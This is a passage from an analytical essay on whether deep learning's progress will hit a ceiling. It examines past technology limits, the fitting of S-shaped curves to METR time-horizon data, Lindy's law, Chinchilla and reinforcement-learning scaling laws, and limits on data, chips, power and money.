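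Computers kept improving despite the limit on clock speed. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and used them to build several processors that worked in parallel.

### Laws and assumptions

Markov's review helps explain why some of these ceilings held. Shannon's theorem covers every code, and the Betz limit covers every rotor in open air. The predicted limit on lithography covered only the lenses and processes of the late 1970s. Its physics was correct, but engineers could change two of the three numbers in the formula. When a limit starts to obstruct progress, Markov recommends examining its assumptions to find a way around it.

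Limits that rest on few assumptions are usually too far from current technology to be useful. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 100-watt chip with a billion logic gates and a 3-gigahertz clock uses over 10,000 times that much energy per gate per cycle. Markov also compares forecasts for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Two calculations from fundamental physics put its end 150 and 600 years away, while the industry consensus was 10 to 20 years.

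Solar cells show the same trade-off within one technology, as the limit on their efficiency rises when it covers more designs. Live in the Future gives a limit of 29.4 per cent for silicon cells with one junction. For cells with one junction of any material, the limit is about 33.7 per cent. Carnot's formula, which covers every heat engine, allows about 95 per cent between the temperatures of the sun's surface and the Earth.

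Markov did find one broad limit that is reasonably tight. Signals travel no faster than light and processors take up space, so adding processors eventually stops helping. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation that takes one processor a trillion steps would take at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors the chip had.

### How representative are these cases?

Examples like these are not a sound basis for estimating how often predicted limits fail. Henderson studied a single industry, and Markov chose cases to illustrate different kinds of limit. Neither calculated what share of announced limits held.

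Failed predictions also make better stories. Suppose engineers announced 100 limits, of which 70 held and 30 failed. If writers retell 20 of the failures and 10 of the successes, their readers will wrongly think that limits usually fail.

A predicted limit can also seem correct only because people stopped trying to pass it. Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have said that the formula had predicted it. The forecast might even have been self-fulfilling, because companies that believed in the limit would have invested in X-rays and stopped improving lenses.

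### Which kind of limit would deep learning have?

A limit on deep learning as a whole would have to cover future designs too, so it would probably be far beyond what current systems can do. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists physical limits on computation that would apply to any AI, such as the speed of light and quantum noise. But these limits also apply to the human brain, so they can't place a ceiling below human ability. The paper also gives the example of a program that plays checkers perfectly and so cannot improve. That is a true ceiling, but most of the work people want AI to do is unlike a game with a perfect strategy.

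Shannon's theorem shows that a limit can apply to every design and still be close enough to what is achievable to guide engineers. But Shannon had an exact measure of what the engineers wanted, which was bits per second with almost no errors. Most intellectual work has no such measure.

Limits close to present performance are more likely to depend on one design. The lithography forecasts did, and a ceiling based on today's context windows would too. Thompson and Best's approach would be more informative, because they asked which numbers engineers could change, and by how much, before estimating the limit.

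Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, similarly argues that predictions of the end of Moore's law often identified a real physical limit on one technique, but engineers moved on to another and progress continued. Lovely thinks AI works in much the same way, with new methods taking over when gains from old ones level off, but admits that this can't go on forever and notes that Moore's law has slowed.

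Progress that depends on a succession of methods also slows when nothing replaces a method that has run out. Chip makers kept finding new ways to print smaller features, but once they could no longer lower voltages as before, they found no other way to keep clock speeds rising at the old rate. The same well-funded industry and the same engineers were behind both trends. A forecaster in 2000 who trusted the industry to solve its problems would have been right about the number of transistors but wrong about clock speed within five years.

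## Can a ceiling be read from the curve of past progress?

The chip industry failed to foresee the limit on clock speed even though its engineers understood transistors well. Nobody understands deep learning that well, so some forecasters look for its ceiling in the record of progress. They fit an S-shaped curve to past results and see where it levels off. This can work once growth has clearly slowed, but estimates made before then are usually poor.

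### The logistic curve

The best-known S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, which describes growth such as that of bacteria in a dish. If y is the size of the colony, it grows at the rate

growth = r × y × (1 − y/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a very small colony, and K is the ceiling, the largest colony that the dish can feed. The factor in brackets lowers growth by 1 per cent when the colony is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and by half when it is at half its ceiling. Early on, then, a forecaster can learn K only by detecting a tiny shortfall in growth. The size at time t is

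y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

where y₀ is the size at the start. The table follows two colonies that start at 1 and at first almost double every period (r = 0.69).

| Periods | Size if K = 100 | Size if K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |

One colony's ceiling is a hundred times the other's, but after three periods their sizes differ by only 7 per cent. Measurements that could be off by 10 per cent would not separate them. After five periods the gap is about 30 per cent, but by then growth in the colony with the lower ceiling has visibly slowed, from 98 per cent in the first period to 76 per cent in the fifth.

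This comparison assumes that the forecaster knows r. Usually r has to be estimated from the same data, and slightly slower growth looks much like a low ceiling. A colony that has no ceiling and grows by 95.5 per cent every period stays within 2 per cent of the K = 100 colony for the first three periods. By the tenth, it has passed 800, while the K = 100 colony is at 91.

Real growth need not follow the logistic formula either. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Even perfect measurements taken before that point contain no information about the ceiling. They also simulated two epidemics, each in a population of two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The outbreaks matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

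### How large are the errors?

Sandberg and colleagues measured the error using a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They sampled five points before the curve's turning point, where growth is fastest and the curve is at half its ceiling. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, estimated the ceiling from the five points, and repeated the process 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate.

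Those averages make the method look better than it is. The calculation began by assuming the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and someone who ignored the data and guessed the middle of that range, 1, would have been exactly right. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500. Anyone forecasting AI has only one trial, and has no good reason to assume the ceiling is less than twice some known level.

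The errors also tend to go in one direction, with the turning point placed too early and the ceiling too low. Curves fitted before the turning point usually place it close to the date of the forecast and put the ceiling at about twice the current level. In one simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept moving later with the forecast date until the real turning point arrived. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of a ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. Forecasts of "peak oil" went wrong in a similar way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production continued to rise.

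Epidemics are a fairer test than oil, because scientists know how infections spread. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of contagion under lockdown to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past closely, but some settings compatible with the data predicted that cases would level off, while others predicted that they would keep growing exponentially at a slower rate. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak.

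Cases did peak, around 18 April. But the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the 26 per cent was wrong. A decision can change a curve in a way that nobody could have predicted from its earlier part.

After the peak, cases still diverged from the most likely forecast within about two weeks, and estimates of when the epidemic would end ranged over roughly three months. Castro and colleagues then used the model to generate complete data without noise. Data from the growth phase of this simulated epidemic still fit a wide range of outcomes, so better records alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

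Their model also shows why slower growth is an unreliable sign of a ceiling. Even a lockdown too weak to stop an epidemic slows its growth. The growth then becomes exponential again, with a longer doubling time. A slowdown in AI could likewise be the start of a plateau or a change to slower growth that continues for years.

Estimates of a ceiling become usable soon after the turning point, at least for a single outbreak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where statistical fits could detect each turning point only 5 to 10 days after it happened. The second wave's turning point came on 24 May, when growth was fastest. A curve fitted to data up to 25 May gave a ceiling of 223 cases, and four days later the estimate was 271. From 31 May onwards, every estimate was within 2 per cent of 249.

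### A plateau fitted to AI's progress

The best-known curve of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the tasks take people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

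*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. It estimated the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point, so if the horizon was around two hours then, the implied ceiling is about four hours.

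By then METR already had a higher estimate for a model outside their data. In January METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to more than 20. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, so even the low end was above four hours.

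How Ge and colleagues measured error helps to explain the early plateau. They minimised the squared error of the horizon itself, while METR fits its logarithm. Missing a 180-minute horizon by 10 per cent is an error of 18 minutes, or 324 when squared. Guessing 8 minutes for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4, is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 16. The last few models therefore determined most of the fit, and a brief slowdown among them could look like a turning point.

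Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, lists this paper first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The *World Energy Outlook* is second. It repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but installations kept growing at much the same rate. Third are the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the rates levelling off when they in fact kept falling.

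Alexander is right about the forecasts he lists, but he chose them to make this point. He leaves out the plateaus that people predicted correctly and the forecasts that extended a trend too far, such as the one for 10-gigahertz processors. He is also a little hard on Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they weren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the data couldn't rule out a plateau, and they were right, because an exponential and a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fit the same data equally well. Their stronger claim, that the data did not support exponential growth, depended on the fit.

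### How long do trends last?

If nobody can see the end of a trend in its curve, its age may still be a clue. Alexander thinks the best way to predict a trend is to understand what drives it. For a trend that we don't understand, he falls back on Lindy's law, which says that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version in 1993. If a trend has lasted P years, then

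probability that it lasts at least f more years = P / (P + f)

The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50 per cent chance that we are in the first half, with more time remaining than has passed. A six-year-old trend therefore has a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another six years and a 33 per cent chance of lasting at least another twelve. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22 per cent chance that the trend ends within two years.

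That figure depends on when the trend began. If we count from 2012, when a neural network first won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, the chance that the trend ends within two years is about 12 per cent. METR's researchers thought that the growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024. Counting from then gives 50 per cent. The rule gives no basis for choosing a start date.

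The rule can also be badly wrong about things whose typical lifetime we know. It gives a woman of 90 an even chance of reaching 180. It works only for things with no typical lifetime, and technological trends may have one. For example, if every trend had a 10 per cent chance of ending each year whatever its age, the chance of surviving six more years would always be 53 per cent. The rule gives 50 per cent for a trend that is six years old, but only 14 per cent for one that started last year.

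We also don't come across trends at random moments. If every trend lasted ten years and people started to talk about it only after the sixth, the trends under discussion would on average be eight years old and have two years left, but the rule would give them an even chance of lasting eight more. If people get excited about trends in their first year, the rule underestimates how long they will last.

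Sandberg and colleagues add that this argument about time can't be applied to height on the curve. An S-curve is near its bottom or its top for most of its duration, so we are least likely to be halfway up. Yet early fits tend to place us at about that height.

Even a good estimate of how long a trend will last leaves its ceiling very uncertain. At one doubling every four months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 64 in two more years and about 260,000 in six. A trend may also end with faster growth rather than a plateau. Where we know of a constraint, such as the money available for computing, we should use that knowledge instead of the rule.

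### When one S-curve follows another

Growth can stay steady even as each method behind it levels off, as happened with Moore's law. Lovely calls the succession of methods in AI a "relay race of S-curves", which researchers keep going by constantly running experiments. In 2024, for example, OpenAI released o1 just as reports of diminishing returns from larger models began to appear. It was the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

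The S-curves add up to steady growth only if new ones arrive in time. If each method improves performance tenfold over two years and then stops, and a successor is always ready, performance rises tenfold every two years. If a successor instead arrives six years after the previous method began, performance is flat for four years. The idea of successive S-curves doesn't determine how long these flat stretches last. Alexander himself uses the airspeed record as an example of progress that ended after several generations of technology. The record of about 3,500 kilometres per hour dates from 1976, and nobody has had enough reason to pay for a faster kind of aircraft.

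Long gaps in progress are more likely when it depends on a few major breakthroughs than on many small improvements. If breakthroughs arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance of none in the next four years is 14 per cent. If progress comes from an average of a hundred small improvements a year, the number typically varies by only about 10 per cent from one year to the next, and the curve looks smooth. Lovely describes constant experiments, which is closer to the second case.

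Ge and colleagues propose something closer to the first. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own logistic curve. They also prove a more general result for any fixed number of technologies that multiply together and reach their turning points in sequence. If three technologies each double every period, their product at first grows eightfold per period. Growth slows to fourfold when the first levels off, slows to twofold when the second does, and stops when the third does. On this view, growth that looks exponential today could come from one technology that hasn't yet reached its ceiling.

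Their fit put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, followed by a plateau unless someone made another breakthrough of the same size. The second date was still in the future when they wrote, and they had only about a year of data on reasoning models. The number of technologies is crucial under their theorem, but they chose two partly because companies publish too little to support a finer division.

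### A ceiling of the test or of the technology?

All these methods depend on accurate measurements, but a test can have a ceiling of its own. Exam scores flatten as students approach full marks, even if the students are still learning.

A time horizon has no maximum, so METR's chart fails differently. To find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The longest of its 228 tasks are about 30 hours long, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). As models solved more of the hard tasks, METR had less evidence for its estimates, which is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR (2026) described in March how correcting a mistake in the statistical model cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those of older models less. On its tracking page, *Task-Completion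 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

Newer results suggest that 16 hours was a limit of the old test, not of the models. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. The figures also give no support to the plateau that Ge and colleagues' two-part model predicted, though it is early to judge, five months after that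 model's last turning point.

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's older data and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on the chart. They don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially, but they see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. If month-long tasks are much harder for models than week-long ones, the horizon could level off while the models improve as fast as before. If they are hardly any harder, the horizon could rise sharply with little improvement in the models.

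A test can also hide a ceiling by leaving out the work where models do badly. Most of METR's original tasks had answers that a program could check, and developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning. The November update added tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness in late 2026, but a single round of tests can't show whether it is shrinking.

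Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's own staff use its models. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is good evidence against reading the chart as a measure of all research work, but weaker evidence of a ceiling, because the data cover only four months at one company and the length of the tasks was still growing.

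## What do scaling laws and supplies of data, computing power and money reveal in advance?

METR's chart shows when models improved, but not how much text and computing power the improvement took. Scaling laws relate a model's loss or score to the resources that went into it. Developers fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to estimate the result of a much larger one. Several of these laws contain a constant that looks like a ceiling on performance.

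### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known example comes from DeepMind. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss on predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its training set grow, but E stays the same.

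The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should then have a loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the loss should be

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second model needs 100 times as much computation. That increase cuts the reducible part of the loss by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

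The team built Chinchilla, the smaller of the two, to test its own advice. An earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, implied that a developer with 100 times as much computing power should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each roughly tenfold. Chinchilla took the same computation to train as Gopher, DeepMind's previous model, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on about four times as much text. It correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, while Gopher managed 60.0 per cent. Forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4 per cent. The older law had described what developers achieved with a given amount of computation when they used too much of it to make models larger.

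### How reliable is the estimate of E?

The constant E should be the loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. Nobody can measure that, so the estimate depends on how well the formula holds outside the range of the experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula.

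| | Original fit (2022) | Re-estimate (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times as much of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two versions describe the same experiments and nearly agree about Chinchilla. But the original predicts that the larger model will reach 1.81, slightly below the re-estimate's minimum for any model.

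A mistake in the original fitting procedure accounts for much of the difference. The software averaged its errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped searching too early. The published margins of error were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03.

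The practical advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text has held up better than the constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed the advice. This advice depends on how the loss changes among models that people can train, which is easier to check than a value at infinity.

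A formula can also fit the data well but extrapolate badly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on the same training runs. On all the runs, both formulas account for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss. On one smaller selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula still accounts for 95 per cent, but its error far outside the fitted range is about six times that of the alternative.

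Small models are also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, the η of the first section. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings for each size of model, they could see no law. The law became clear at 64 combinations and accurate at 256. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Bad tuning can therefore distort a forecast. If the small models are badly tuned, improvement with size looks faster than it is, and if the large ones are, the curve appears to flatten.

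### Why E is not a ceiling on ability

Suppose a text records only the results of fair coin tosses. The best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss. More training can't lower that, but a predictor with that loss has already learned everything there is to know about the coin. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E the same way, as the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor of the text.

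A model that reached E would therefore predict human writing as well as anything could. As the example of the chemist showed, that can take more skill than writing the text did. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) says he believes such a model could automate most intellectual work. He offers no proof, but his view shows how odd it would be to treat E as a human-level ceiling.

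The constant is also specific to one collection of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a large collection of web pages, and its constants imply an E of about 1.87. We can't tell from that figure and DeepMind's which collection would produce the more capable model, because text made of endlessly repeated sentences would have an E near zero, yet a model would learn almost nothing from it.

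Finally, the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045. An engineer might overlook such a small change on a chart of the loss, but someone who needed the answers would notice the improvement immediately.

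### Does a lower loss mean better results?

Developers would like to predict scores on particular tasks from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, changed direction, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to be useful.

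The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in another. The two studies shared some training text but differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too alike, while the other found a trend across a wider range of losses. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it. But the results are a good reason not to infer a limit on task performance from a scaling law for loss.

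Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same text have much the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes and architectures differ. This helps developers compare designs cheaply, but they can't use it to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that nobody has reached.

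### Sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and they called such abilities emergent. If abilities really appear without warning, a lack of improvement so far is poor evidence of a limit, because the next model might succeed.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way researchers score a task can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10, which goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent as p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent. Scores therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply if the test accepts only fully correct answers, but improve steadily if it gives credit for each correct token.

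This explains some jumps, and it gives forecasters something to measure before an ability appears. But Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which certain abilities still appeared suddenly even when researchers changed the scoring. The objection also matters less to someone who uses the model. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the jump from a useless program to a working one is real for the user.

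### Breaks that earlier data cannot reveal

Even a smooth measure can change its behaviour at some scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe many results with several power laws joined end to end. With one join, or break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is whatever the developer increases, and a is the level that the error approaches. The break is at x = d. The constant c₁ gives the change in slope there, and a small f makes the change sharp.

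If f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, the last factor is 0.9999 when x is half of d, so a forecaster would have to measure the error to within 0.01 per cent to see any sign of the break. When x is twice d, the factor is 0.5, and the error is half what the earlier trend implied.

Caballero and colleagues trained a small network to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster once it had about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than 1,000 training runs for each number of examples, they could predict the rest of the error curve accurately only if they included results from networks trained on at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, they still needed results from about 415 examples onwards.

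Their formula extrapolated better than four older ones on 69 per cent of the image tasks and 75 per cent of the language tasks they tested. So a forecaster who has data from beyond a break can often predict well. But the constant a is the final level only if no further break follows, and Caballero and colleagues know of no way to predict what happens after a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Since c₁ can be negative, an unseen break could either slow progress or speed it up.

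Long extrapolations sometimes succeed. Patel quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes predicting the model's performance from runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation. The training method was the same throughout, which is the most favourable case for extrapolation.

### Can theory derive the curve?

If theorists could derive a scaling law from the data and the network, they might also be able to predict where it stops holding. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues use geometry to explain the shape of scaling curves. Suppose a network learns a smooth function by filling in the gaps between training examples. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The error therefore falls as a power of the amount of data, and more slowly when the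 data vary in more ways.

Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text takes a great many separate skills, and that a network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s), the skills still missing after the first n account for a share of the text proportional to 1/n^s. With s = 0.34, a network that learned ten times as many skills would cut the error from missing skills by a little over half. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

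Neither theory predicts an end to progress. In both, the error keeps shrinking, but further reductions take more and more resources. Progress would end if the list of skills were finite, or if gradient descent couldn't learn some skill on which many others depended, but the theories provide no way to check either condition. They also take the number of dimensions or the frequency of the skills as given. Predicting scaling laws remains one of the ten open questions that Simon and colleagues list.

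Theorists who try to explain scaling laws also need those laws to be accurate. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original Chinchilla constants have played a part in such theoretical work. A theory that derived b = 0.28 exactly would have looked very successful in 2023, but the better estimate is 0.37.

### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own, and one of them has an explicit ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had held back. They fitted its success rate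 with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling on the success rate. M is the computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, about the value they found for their best method, the model has made 90 per cent of its possible gain when C is three times M, and 99 per cent when C is ten times M.

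To test the curve, they fitted it to the first part of a run and then let the run continue. A fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 16,000, and a fit to the first 50,000 matched them up to 100,000. In three repeats of the same training, the estimates of A varied by about 0.02. This is better evidence than most claimed ceilings have, because the forecasts came before the later data. But the forecasts reached only about two or three times as far as the data used for the fit.

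The ceiling, A, depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, a different loss function and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the computation. Other popular changes, such as different ways of averaging the loss, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

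So A is a ceiling for one model, trained in one way on one set of problems. It is still useful to engineers, because some methods that look best early in training have a lower A and fall behind later. But forecasting the future of deep learning would require knowing how far future engineers will raise A, which can't be inferred from the curve.

A good fit to an S-shaped curve may not show that there is a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which the success rate rises by the same amount every time the computation doubles. Both fit its training data almost perfectly, although only the S-shaped curve has a plateau. The simpler law must fail eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, but most training runs end before reaching a plateau because it usually appears so late. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the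 computation in maths and less reliable in coding and planning.

The total budget sets a limit on this kind of training that is easier to foresee. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased the computation it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. They also report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used only 3.75 per cent as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting from there could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much computation as pretraining. Tenfold increases can't continue for many generations unless the total budget grows just as fast.

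### Will the text run out?

Limits on inputs are easier to forecast than limits on ability, because people can count tokens, chips and dollars. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The forecast did not count private text or text generated by models.

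The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much that shortage would raise the loss. With 300 trillion tokens and unlimited parameters, the original fit gives a loss of 1.73 and the re-estimate gives 1.83, only 0.04 and 0.01 above their respective values of E. So once developers had used all the text, more text of the same kind would hardly lower the loss. However, the formula was fitted to training sets of up to 500 billion tokens, and this calculation applies it to 600 times as many. The small remaining improvement could also include rare skills that matter a great deal.

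The sceptic in Patel's debate was much more pessimistic. He assumed that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 operations, and concluded that developers had 100,000 times too little data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that suited Chinchilla, 10^35 operations would require about 580,000 trillion tokens. That is about 2,000 times a supply of 300 trillion, so the size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much of the world's text is good enough to count. It depends even more on the 10^35 figure, which rests on a loose extrapolation from loss to ability.

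The best ratio of training text to parameters also depends on the model's design. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by gradually filling in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. For the same amount of computation, these models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and correspondingly fewer parameters. A shortage of text would therefore affect them sooner than models that write from left to right.

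Developers can also use models to generate new text, called synthetic data. Patel's optimist argued that models would learn from their own successful attempts. His sceptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities. This was a fair point in December 2023, but reasoning models have since weakened it, at least in maths and programming.

Developers can make up for a shortage of text by using computing power to generate synthetic data. Suppose a model solves one problem in 100 and a program picks out the correct solutions. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the developer has to generate a million tokens, on average, to get one usable solution of 10,000 tokens. If the model improves and solves one problem in ten, the developer needs to generate only 100,000. Where no reliable check exists, the stock of human writing remains a constraint.

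### Chips, power and money

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on about 216 trillion tokens, which would take 1.3 × 10^28 operations. Suppose each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second and uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 1.5 million chips and 3 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $60 billion, although the developer could reuse them.

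Each of these numbers is a constraint that someone can check years ahead. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the number under construction limits how large a training run can be in two or three years. But the developer could train for 200 days with half as many chips, or divide the work between several sites so that no single power grid had to supply all the electricity.

Under the same assumptions, the electricity needed for 10^35 operations would equal about 300 years of the world's present energy use. No developer has used anywhere near that much, yet models can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week. Those tasks aren't the same as writing a scientific paper, but the comparison suggests that the sceptic's figure was far too high. He counted tokens carefully enough, but he probably overestimated how much training an ability would need.

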